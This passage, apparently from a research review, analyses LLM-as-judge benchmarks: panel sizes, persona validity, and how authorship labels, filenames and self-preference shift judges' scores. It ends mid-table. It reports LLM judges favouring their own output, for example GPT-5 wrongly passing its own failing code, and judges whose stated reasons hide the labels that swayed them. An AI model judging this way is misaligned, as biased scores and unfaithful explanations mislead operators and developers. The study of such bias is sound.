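A benchmark can meet both of Kang's conditions and still be useless, for instance if it gives every text a 5. Kang therefore separates validity, which the theorem covers, from usefulness, which depends on whether the benchmark can distinguish the texts that developers want to compare.

Suppose two texts have long-run average scores that differ by Δ, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ. Each text gets its own L judges. If the mean ratings follow a bell curve, the observed gap between them has an average of Δ and a variance of 2σ²/L. A standard bound on the tail of a bell curve then gives

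chance that the worse text scores at least as high ≤ exp(−LΔ²/4σ²)

Kang defines the *signal-to-noise ratio* of the pair as Δ²/2σ², so the bound becomes exp(−L/2 × ratio). A benchmark has to handle many pairs, some of them much closer than others. Its *discriminability* κ is a ratio that all but a small share q of the pairs reach, counting only pairs that differ by at least the smallest change a developer cares about. To keep the bound below δ for those pairs, the operator needs

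L ≥ (2/κ) log(1/δ)

where log is the natural logarithm. For a pair picked at random, the chance of a wrong order is then at most q + δ, because the rule promises nothing about the closest pairs.

If κ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the rule gives 100 × log 20, or about 300, judges for each text. A κ of 0.02 means that the two averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, or 0.4 of a mark if σ is 2. The rule is cautious, since an exact calculation using the normal distribution gives a 0.7% chance of error with 300 judges, and 136 judges would be enough to bring the chance down to 5%.

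Kang used this rule to estimate how many personas the TextBO benchmark needs, treating one edit to the advertising prompt as the smallest change that matters. For each of the eight imaginary products, Kang took ten improvement steps, tested ten variants of each step, and estimated κ from the 100 comparisons, with q and δ both set to 0.05.

| Product | κ | Personas needed per prompt |
|---|---|---|
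| Swiss wristwatch | 0.005 | 1,303 |
| Plant-based burger | 0.005 | 1,180 |
| Eco-lodge | 0.009 | 637 |
| Wireless earbuds | 0.023 | 259 |
| Banking app | 0.030 | 203 |
| Project-management software | 0.075 | 80 |
| Meditation app | 0.131 | 46 |
| Electric family car | 0.132 | 46 |

The benchmark's 200 personas are too few for five of the eight products, though only slightly too few for the banking app. Kang considers 200 reasonable and 500 more conservative, but 500 would still be too few for the lodge, the burger and the watch.

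The rule assumes that judges err independently, and LLM judges may not. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) compares judges' ratings with the average opinion of a group of people. Adding people to a committee brought its mean rating much closer to that average, while adding LLM judges helped only a little. The suggested explanation is that different LLMs are less independent of one another than people are. The rule also assumes a fresh set of judges for each text, but some persona benchmarks reuse one set. The benchmark in *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), for example, uses the same personas for every model that attempts a given task. Reuse makes comparisons between models more precise, but the result describes those personas more than the population they came from.

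Discriminability measures only how well a benchmark separates texts by its own standard. The program that counts words has no noise, so it can distinguish any two texts of different lengths with a single judge. However, its scores don't measure what customers like.

### How closely personas match people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins built from the same survey that supplies TextBO's personas. About 2,000 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions. Peng and colleagues invited them back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and put the same questions to their twins. Across the outcomes, the twins' mean answer differed from the people's by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. By the researchers' estimate, that is about as inaccurate as a mean from 10 people, and adding more twins would not correct it.

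The twins also predicted individuals poorly. Across people, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was only about 0.20. Accuracy, measured by closeness on the answer scale, was 0.748 for the twins, 0.734 for the same model with no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers. However, a benchmark that reports a mean can still be useful when individual predictions are weak. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that randomly reassigning the simulated answers to different people would not change the overall results.

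In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's. If personas' ratings spread half as widely as people's around the same difference in averages, κ is four times as large, and the panel-size rule requires a quarter as many judges. An operator therefore cannot use the figures for TextBO to determine how many people a human test would need.

For ranking advertisements, the difference between two texts matters more than the level of either score. The most favourable evidence on differences comes from survey experiments. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 experiments with 469 effects. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of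 0.85 between simulated and actual effects. But *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that the correlations were low for field experiments, which include A/B tests of advertisements.

Digital twins did worse on 12 well-known experiments about biases in judgement, which Wang and colleagues reconstructed from the twins' published answers. The twins showed seven of the effects in the right direction, reversed four and missed one. In one reversal, the sunk-cost effect was −0.62 standard deviations in people and +0.91 in the twins. The twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, so Wang and colleagues also compared older and newer models on a study of how far American Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility. The true overestimates ranged from 24 to 38 points. GPT-4.1-mini's figures were off by 45 points on average, GPT-5.4's by 23, and the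 best model's, Qwen3.8-27B, by 16.

Benomar and colleagues tested whether personas could predict which version wins a real A/B test. They built 935 personas from shoppers' behaviour and used 40 past tests with clear outcomes, 20 measuring clicks and 20 measuring subscriptions. When each persona rated the two versions side by side, the panel picked the winner in 75% of the click tests and 80% of the subscription tests. When the same personas rated each version separately, the figures fell to 40% and 45%, no better than chance. The standard errors are about 10 percentage points, and the gap was smaller with two other Claude models. Even so, the rating format mattered more than the number of personas, since 100 did about as well as all 935. TextBO's judge rates one advertisement at a time, the format that did badly in this study.

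Personas can also do worse than a model given no specific persona. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) used 188 Upworthy headline tests to compare ten demographic personas with an LLM told only to act as a generic reader. With GPT-4.1, the personas picked the winning headline 42% of the time and the generic reader 62%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it was 39% and 55%. But in Benomar and colleagues' study, the full panel easily beat the same model without personas, which scored 45% on clicks and 65% on subscriptions. Differences in how detailed the personas were may explain part of the disagreement. When Benomar and colleagues reduced their personas to demographic facts, accuracy on subscriptions fell from 80% to 30%.

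Calibrating personas against human answers can correct some of their errors. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), the uncorrected personas' estimates for population subgroups were off by 18.3 percentage points with one model and 15.1 with another. Assuming that all subgroups were alike gave a smaller error of 11.6 points. The best version of calibration against real survey answers cut the personas' errors to 4.9 and 4.4 points.

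Even with calibration, however, a small human sample cannot replace a large one. Wang and colleagues examined a method that combines a small human sample with a large number of twins. It reduces the variance of the result by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between people and their twins within each version of an experiment. The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.26, which is equivalent to adding about 7 people for every 100, and the median was 0.028, which is equivalent to adding almost none. In simulated studies that recruited only 90% of their planned participants, the twins could not make up for the missing 10% in any of the 12 experiments. Benomar and colleagues suggest using personas only to screen out clearly inferior advertisements and having real customers decide among the rest.

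## Identical work shown with different labels of origin

The most direct way to test whether a benchmark is method-blind, with either human or persona judges, is to keep the text fixed and change only what the judges learn about its origin. Ordinary scores cannot isolate the effect of a label, because the texts differ as well as the labels. If texts marked "AI-generated" average half a mark less than texts marked "human", the raters may dislike the label, or the AI texts may be worse. When the same text is scored under each label, quality cannot explain a gap in scores, and a gap too large for chance violates Kang's condition.

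Experimenters usually assign the labels at random and show each human rater a text only once, since anyone who saw it twice under different labels would guess the purpose. Including an unlabelled version also helps them tell whether a gap in scores between two labels is a bonus for the first, a penalty for the second, or both.

### Human raters

Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine*, showed 527 people the same paragraph of dating advice written by ChatGPT. They told some participants that ChatGPT had written it and others that another online worker had. The ChatGPT label lowered the paragraph's average ratings on a 7-point scale from 5.74 to 5.41 for quality, from 5.85 to 5.30 for effectiveness and from 5.78 to 5.02 for authenticity. Participants who saw that label were also less willing to recommend the advice.

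In an earlier study, 168 people who didn't know the sources preferred the same paragraph to advice from human writers, rating it 1.04 points higher on quality and 0.39 points higher on authenticity. The label's penalty is less than half the lead on quality but nearly twice the lead on authenticity, so the label could reverse the ranking on authenticity. This comparison is rough because the two studies recruited from different websites and the label experiment used only one paragraph.

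An AI label can also make advice more persuasive. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022) gave 154 people 18 word puzzles each. Participants had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "ball" for "base", "room" and "bowling". After answering, they received advice attributed either to an algorithm trained on similar puzzles or to the consensus of other people, and could change their answer. They changed 31% of their answers when they believed the advice came from an algorithm and 18% when they believed it came from people. The algorithm label had this effect whether the advice was good or bad.

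Bogert and colleagues measured how often people used advice, not how highly they rated it, so the two results do not contradict each other. The task probably matters too. When Osborne and Bailey asked people whose advice they would prefer on ten topics, they preferred AI only for technology and software, and their preference for human advice was strongest for relationships. An operator therefore can't assume that showing raters an AI label will lower the scores.

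A famous name can have a much larger effect than either of these labels. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith was a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Inoua was a research associate at the same institute, with 42 citations. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and the version they received named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither. The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation had not named an author.

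| Author shown on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers judged the paper more favorably with Smith's name on it, and less favorably with Inoua's, than with no name. They also rated it higher under Smith's name on all six specific questions they answered, such as whether the data supported the conclusions.

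Other reviewers saw an author's name in the invitation itself. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review a paper by Smith and 28.5% agreed to review one by Inoua. Those who agreed to review the paper knowing it was Inoua's were milder than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation. A label can therefore change who reviews a paper as well as the marks it gets, and here the change in reviewers partly offset the penalty for Inoua's name.

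A reviewer could defend taking Smith's name into account, since his record is some evidence that his paper is sound and a busy reader may reasonably use it. But an editor who also knows who wrote the paper counts that record twice, once directly and once through the reviewers' recommendations. Considering names when scoring a benchmark would give a well-known laboratory's entry a higher score than an identical entry from a newcomer.

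### The same labels shown to LLMs

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested people and LLMs in the same experiment. The human-written texts came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of those styles, and the judges chose which of the two versions fitted each style better. Some judges saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw reversed labels. The table shows how often judges chose GPT-4's version.

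| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 LLMs | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Going from correct to reversed labels raised the AI version's share by 13.7 percentage points among people and by 34.3 among LLMs. This comparison gives a high estimate of the labels' effect, because reversing them helps one text and hurts the other. Compared with no labels, correct labels lowered the share of GPT-4's version by 7.5 points among people and by 19.6 among LLMs.

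The labels were also uneven, because one named a celebrated author. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on LLMs with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with a label crediting "an award-winning AI". The bias was about as large each time. They did not repeat the test on people, so Queneau's reputation may explain some of the effect there. In a second study, 14 models judged texts written by all 14, and the bias in favour of the human label was 25.8 points.

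Labels that name particular models can lead judges to favor one company's product over another's. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten blog posts on the same ten titles. The three models then judged all 30 posts with no labels, with true labels, and with two sets of false labels. Posts labeled "Claude" tended to be judged more favorably and posts labeled "Gemini" less favorably, whichever model had written them. Claude picked its own post as the best on a title 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels, and 18.5% when its posts were labeled "Gemini". Gemini picked its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels but only 11.3% with true labels. Ten titles is a small sample, and the models are now old, but differences this large are hard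 to attribute to chance.

The effect of a label can also depend on what the text says. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on political, social and health topics. Each model rated every statement under ten descriptions of its source, for a total of 192,000 ratings. With no source given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rating model and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, showed the largest drop, at 6.2 percentage points overall and 24.4 on international politics.

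In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to accept the One-China principle. On the war in Gaza, however, the Chinese label raised its agreement by 1.2 points. This experiment measured agreement rather than quality, so it is less like a benchmark than the others, but it gives a reason to test labels on many different texts.

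### Filenames

The labels in these experiments were explicit statements about authorship. Popov varied filenames, which are subtler and easy for an operator to overlook. The four documents were an article on junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a model exam answer and an extract from a popular book. Popov had written all of them without AI help, and none had appeared online. Each document had six possible filenames: a neutral one, two that credited "Sergey" or "Chen", and three that credited ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

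The judges were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each had to mark the quality of the writing from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, with no explanation. Popov showed each judge every combination of document and filename 152 times, in separate conversations, and collected 10,944 marks for about $36.

| Average difference in marks | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
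| Any AI name, compared with neutral or "Sergey" | −0.09 | +0.12 | −0.20 |
| A rival AI's name, compared with neutral | −0.02 | +0.28 | −0.18 |
| The judge's own family, compared with rivals | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| "Chen", compared with "Sergey" | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The many repetitions keep the standard errors between 0.006 and 0.02, so most of these differences are clearly not due to chance. But AI names lowered the marks from two judges and raised them from the third. The judges didn't consistently favour their own model families either. Only Gemini 4 Argon gave higher marks to work under its own name, and the increase was slight.

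The averages hide much larger effects on single documents. Sonnet scored the exam answer 0.75 higher when the filename credited Claude than when it credited a rival, but it scored the book extract 0.56 lower and the chess article 0.49 lower. These differences nearly cancel, so the average is only −0.10. Sonnet also showed the largest tested effect on a single document, scoring the chess article 0.77 higher when the filename credited a rival than when it was neutral.

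Four documents are too few to tell whether such reversals are typical, so Popov ran a second experiment. Each of three LLMs wrote a text for each of 30 briefs, ten of them academic, ten for general readers and ten for reports. The same three judges marked each of the 90 texts twelve times under each of eight filenames, giving 25,920 marks. All three judges gave lower marks under AI names than under human ones, by 0.11 to 0.13 on average. On the earlier, human-written documents, Sonnet had tended to give higher marks under AI names.

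Popov then split the variation caused by filenames into a part that was the same for every text and a part that depended on the text. The constant part made up about 64% of the variation for Sol and 63% for Argon, but only 18% for Sonnet. The reversals in the first experiment were therefore not limited to its four documents. For Sonnet, a filename's average effect is a poor predictor of its effect on a new text.

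The effect also depended on how the judge received the file. In the main experiment, with the filename typed into the prompt, crediting Claude raised Sonnet's average mark for the exam answer by 0.69. Popov repeated this case through Anthropic's software, with another Claude model starting the conversations with Sonnet. The filename then made a difference of only 0.01 when the text was still in the prompt, but crediting Claude lowered the mark by 0.28 when Sonnet opened an uploaded file.

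Popov checked only one document and one judge in this way, but the result shows that testing a judge with text pasted into a prompt does not establish how labels affect it when it reads uploaded files. The method of submission changed the marks even more than the labels did. Without a label, the same exam answer averaged 3.56, 5.57 or 4.77 depending on how it was submitted.

### "Your own" and "another model"

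If Claude gives higher scores to work labelled "Claude", it may be favouring itself, or it may have learnt from its training data that people think well of Claude. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by leaving out the names. To keep judges from recognising a writing style, they started with a pool of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, covering events, characters, settings and styles. Ten LLMs each selected 20 ingredients as the most useful for a single story, and repeated this 30 times. The resulting 300 lists were the submissions, and all their wording came from the pool.

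In the first experiment, the same ten models scored all 300 unlabeled lists from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the ingredients depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. Seven of the ten gave their own lists higher average scores than other models' lists. The gap was 1.09 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's lists highly, so Kimi's high scores for them may have been accurate.

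Chae and colleagues estimated how much higher a judge scored its own lists after allowing for how harsh each judge was and how good each model's lists were. The estimate was +0.181 across all judges, apparently a small but clear self-preference, but it fell to +0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Those two judges hardly distinguished between lists, giving at least 81% of their scores at two neighbouring values on every criterion.

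A judge that can't tell good lists from bad can easily look biased in this calculation. It gives its own lists the same score as everyone else's, so if the other judges rate its lists poorly, the equal score counts as favouritism.

Chae and colleagues also analyzed all ten judges together, which addresses the concern that dropping two after seeing their scores had removed an effect. This analysis let the size of self-preference differ between judges. The average stayed at +0.181, but its 95% confidence interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44, which includes zero. Self-preference varied widely between judges, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.41. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a bias that all LLM judges share, but weaker evidence that any particular judge is impartial.

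The second experiment added labels. For each judge, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of lists, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored each list alone, with a prompt that either called it "your own selection" or attributed it to "another language model". Each label was true half the time.

| Who had really made the list | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
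|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.43, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges scored lists higher when the label named the judge itself than when it named another model. Compared with their scores for unlabelled lists, six judges gave higher scores to lists labelled as their own and lower scores to lists labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for lists labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for lists labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered scores for lists labelled as another model's more.

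People don't normally ask models to judge lists of story ingredients, so Chae and colleagues repeated the label experiment with 90 research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. In a benchmark that combines several criteria, a label's opposing effects could therefore partly cancel out in the total.

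This looks inconsistent with Popov's finding that judges did not reliably favour files named after their own family. One likely reason is that "your own selection" states directly that the work is the judge's own, whereas Sonnet has to connect the filename "Document_from_Claude.md" with itself. The filename also evokes whatever Sonnet has learnt about Claude's reputation. But even a direct statement does not always lead a model to favour the work. When Germani and Spitale told models that they had written a statement themselves, three of the four agreed with it less than when no source was given.

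### Labels that judges do not mention

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether the explanations LLM judges give for their verdicts reveal a label's influence. They gave six LLM judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and asked them to choose the better text in each pair and briefly explain why. They followed each pair with a sentence about each text, for example that one was written in 2025 and the other in 1950. They then swapped the sentences and asked again, recording how much the swap changed the judges' choices and how often the explanations mentioned the label.

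Claude 3 Haiku favoured stories labelled as recent by 71 percentage points, but never mentioned the date in its reasons. Gemma 3 favoured stories labelled as human-written over ones labelled as machine-written by 45 points, and mentioned the source in 1.5% of its reasons. Some judges mentioned the labels more often on the factual questions. When the labels called one author educated and the other uneducated, Qwen3-235B referred to the author's education in 76% of its reasons on those questions but only 13% on the stories, although the education labels shifted its choices on the stories by 74 points.

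The opposite mismatch also occurred. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on the factual questions, but swapping the ethnicity labels changed its choices by only 3 points. Gender labels had little effect on any of the judges. These mismatches mean that whether a judge mentions a label is not evidence of whether the label influenced its choices. The judges tested were older models, and newer ones may explain themselves more faithfully, but swapping the labels measures the influence directly in either case.

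### Whether the effects are large enough to matter

Most of Popov's average effects are only 0.1 or 0.2 on a 10-point scale, but the judges used much less than the whole scale. All 10,944 marks in the first experiment lay between 2.5 and 6.8. GPT-6.1 Sol's marks lay between 4.6 and 6.5, so a shift of 0.2 is about a tenth of its range. Sonnet's average marks for its highest- and lowest-rated documents were 1.9 apart, and changing the filename on the book extract could move its mark by up to 0.85, or 44% of that gap.

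The range is narrow partly because Popov deliberately picked texts that were not very good, so that the marks would have room to rise. A benchmark with both terrible and excellent entries would produce a wider spread. But entries near the top of a leaderboard tend to be close together, so a shift of 0.2 can easily decide their order. Such a shift matters much less if the benchmark is only used to separate competent work from nonsense.

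A small shift in a judge's ratings can change which text it chooses. If a judge would give two advertisements 7.0 and 7.1, lowering the second score by 0.2 changes it by only 3% but makes the first advertisement win. Saraf and colleagues found that the same labels shifted ratings by at most 12 percentage points but votes for the best post by up to 50.

A small average shift can also include large changes to individual marks. Sonnet gave 3.5, 4.5 or 5.8 in 76% of its replies. When a judge uses so few values, an average loss of 0.1 may mean that nine texts in ten keep their mark and the tenth drops from 4.5 to 3.5. Someone who submits one text will probably see no change, but may lose a full point because of a filename.

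An LLM judge can easily mark the same document many times. Sol's individual marks for the same document and filename usually fell within 0.3 of their average, so a label effect of 0.09 is too small to detect in a single call. Averaging a hundred calls removes most of the random variation, and the label could then decide close rankings.

Some label effects are large enough to see without any of this. Rejection rates for the finance paper differed by more than 40 percentage points depending on the name, and the "own" label in Chae and colleagues' experiment raised scores by 7% of the scale's range.

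### What removing the labels can do

A label cannot affect the score if the judge never sees it. If every reviewer had received the finance paper without a name, Smith and Inoua would have faced the same 48% rejection rate. Huber and colleagues call anonymity on both sides a minimum requirement for unbiased review, and Saraf and colleagues recommend it for benchmarks. Anonymizing usually takes little effort. The operator also has to remove incidental labels such as filenames, and has to remove the names before recruiting reviewers, since a name in the invitation can influence who agrees to take part.

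Anonymity has to apply to every submission, because an anonymous entry among named ones could be at a disadvantage. In Popov's first experiment, work under human names received higher marks on average than work under the neutral filename. Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges ranked text from an "unknown source" below text labelled as an LLM's.

Raters may also find the name elsewhere. Many economists post their papers online long before submitting them to a journal, so a reviewer can search for the title. Huber and colleagues avoided this by keeping their paper offline until they had collected the reviews. Raters can identify AI developers in a similar way if the developers publicise their entries.

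The text itself may contain clues to its origin. Popov mentions invisible watermarks, favourite words and rhythm, all of which are harder to remove than a filename. A judge that favours a style like its own can still do so after every label is removed. Rewriting each submission in a neutral style would hide some of these clues, but the benchmark would then be scoring the rewritten text.

In *self-refinement*, a model writes, criticises and revises a draft, usually in one conversation that identifies the draft as its own. Chae and colleagues warn that this label may distort the model's judgements. Moving the criticism to a fresh conversation would remove the explicit label, but they leave open whether hiding the author works reliably across different kinds of evaluation.

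An operator who can't remove the labels might try to correct for them. Averaging the marks of several LLMs, as Popov suggests, reduces biases that differ from judge to judge, but it would not remove the penalty for AI filenames in the second experiment, which was about the same for all three judges. Subtracting a label's average effect can increase the error for some answers. Sonnet marked files named after Claude 0.10 lower on average than files named after its rivals, so this correction would add 0.10 to their marks. The exam answer already gained 0.75 from Claude's name, so its error would increase to 0.85.

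## Judges that favour work like their own

Even without labels, an LLM judge may score a text higher because it resembles the judge's own writing. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own output above equally good output from others. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards related models' output, for example when one of Google's Gemma models judges another. Like other reactions to style, neither violates Kang's condition, but both make the ranking depend on which judge the operator picked.

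In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models answer the 5,000 prompts in HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants. The same models then judged all the answers against criteria written by people. The table gives scores out of 100 for two of the models, calculated from the study's figures after removing each judge's general leniency.

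| Judge | Gemma 3 4B's answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6 | 46.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.2 | 55.3 |
| Majority vote of five models | 47.7 | 53.8 |

Each model wins by around ten points when it is the judge. By Kang's theorem, swapping one judge for the other only changes the panel. Claude wins the majority vote, although it casts one of the five votes. Gemma 3 4B is a small model and a weaker judge. It agreed with the majority on 71% of the criteria, compared with 88% for Claude, so some of the reversal may come from ordinary mistakes.

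### Recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed one of two early explanations for self-preference, that judges favour their own work because they recognise it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. Without special training, GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised both models' accuracy above 90% after 500 training articles. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues cautioned that this correlation did not prove that recognition causes the preference.

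Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity instead. A language model assigns a probability to each *token* (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. *Perplexity* summarises how predictable the model finds a whole text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text's perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Models usually give their own output high probability, and therefore low perplexity, so a judge that favours low-perplexity text will tend to favour its own, whether or not it can recognise that text as its own.

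Wataoka and colleagues tested models as judges on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had voted for one of two replies. Most of the open models favoured low-perplexity replies, and several did so more strongly than the human voters. For most of these judges, it made little difference whether they had written the reply themselves. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference, but OpenAI didn't release the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity, so the researchers couldn't test whether perplexity explained that preference.

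The familiarity explanation predicts that a judge will also favour other models that write like it, including models from the same family. The recognition explanation predicts this only if the judge mistakes those models' output for its own.

### When a judge is right to prefer its own work

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. To allow for this, Wataoka and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with human votes. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other reply. The researchers used the difference, 0.52, as their measure of bias.

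Even this measure can make a perfect judge look biased. Suppose GPT-4's reply is better in 95% of comparisons, and voters pick the worse reply 10% of the time. They will then prefer the rival's reply in 14% of comparisons, and be wrong in about two-thirds of those. A judge that always identified the better reply would agree with voters 99% of the time when they chose GPT-4 and 32% of the time when they chose the rival, so the measure would give it a bias of 0.67. These figures are invented but plausible, since voters preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of the comparisons used to calculate the 0.52.

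Questions with a known right answer remove the voters' errors but leave another problem. A judge that got a question wrong probably doesn't understand it well, so it may vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a baseline for this. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and a reference model had answered correctly, and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own wrong answer. They then replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to vote again. In symbols, the excess is

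Δ = s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer)

where s is the probability of a vote for the answer in brackets over the reference model's correct one.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5% of the vote and other models' wrong answers 35.2%, so its own answers had almost no advantage. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% and others' 42.7%, an advantage of 19.3 points.

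Across the tests, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on questions they find hard, leaving 10.4% of it above the baseline. Half of the results lost statistical significance once this uncertainty was accounted for. The 89.6% matches a plain average of the percentage reductions in self-preference across 50 combinations of judge and test. In 16 of these, the reduction exceeds 100% because the judge preferred other models' wrong answers to its own. Counting those as 100% would lower the average to about 85%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

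On MMLU, the excess for five Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. The judges were mostly small or dated models, so the 10.4% average is a poor estimate of the bias that remains in current ones.

Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiment. When GPT-4's summary was the worse of two, GPT-4 gave it just under half the vote, but it gave other models' worse summaries about two-thirds. By this measure, GPT-4, one of the original examples of self-preference, was biased against its own work. GPT-5 judged which summaries were worse, so this result is less reliable than those from tests with answer keys.

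### Judging against checkable criteria

Pombal and colleagues found much larger effects with criteria that a program can check. In *rubric-based evaluation*, the judge decides whether a submission meets each of several criteria and gives no overall mark. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, a criterion might be "no commas". On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the judge had to predict whether a piece of code would pass each of 5,685 software tests, and running the code showed whether the predictions were right.

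Pombal and colleagues calculated the share of each model's failed criteria that each judge wrongly passed. They divided a judge's rate for its own work by its average rate for models from other families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failures, or 38%, but 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of about 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 30% and 17%, a ratio of 1.8. Qwen 3 235B's ratio was 0.83, which was not clearly different from 1.

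On IFEval the ratios were much closer to 1, and most were not statistically significant. GPT-5 had the highest, 1.47, but that figure was based on only 32 of its own failures.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 passes more of its own failures because it is a better programmer, whose mistakes are subtle and hard for any judge to spot. They compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time, using only software tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failures as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 7.1 times as likely to pass its own as those of GPT-oss-120B, OpenAI's open model. The difficulty of the tests cannot explain these ratios, but the faults in one model's code may still be harder to spot than those in another's.

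The judge may also be repeating its own mistakes rather than showing favouritism. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem when it writes the code, it may misread the problem in the same way when it judges the code, and miss the error. Another model that fails the same test may have made a different mistake, which GPT-5 can catch. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by comparing only wrong answers that matched the judge's own, and their results were similar, though less precise. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that used GPT-5 as its judge would overstate GPT-5's programming ability.

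Pombal and colleagues also tested the two early explanations, recognition and familiarity, on nine open models. They asked each judge whether it had written a piece of work, then split its own work by its answers. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for work that the judges recognised and 0.72 for work that they didn't. The ratio was still 1.48 in the most predictable quarter of texts, although self-preference should have disappeared among texts of similar perplexity if familiarity were the whole explanation. These results favour recognition, but recognised work may differ from unrecognised work in other ways. Length may be one of them, since self-preference was also much stronger on longer pieces of code.

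### Different judges, same answer

Most open-ended questions have no answer key. The best available check for this bias is therefore to compare scores for the same answer from the model that wrote it, or another model in its family, with scores from other judges.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges from four families of open models favour their own family. Judges from each family compared outputs from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. No judge evaluated its own output, so the study measured only family preference. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, and a verdict that changed with the order also counted as a tie.

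| Family that wrote the answers | Average result from its own family's judge | Average result from the other three judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
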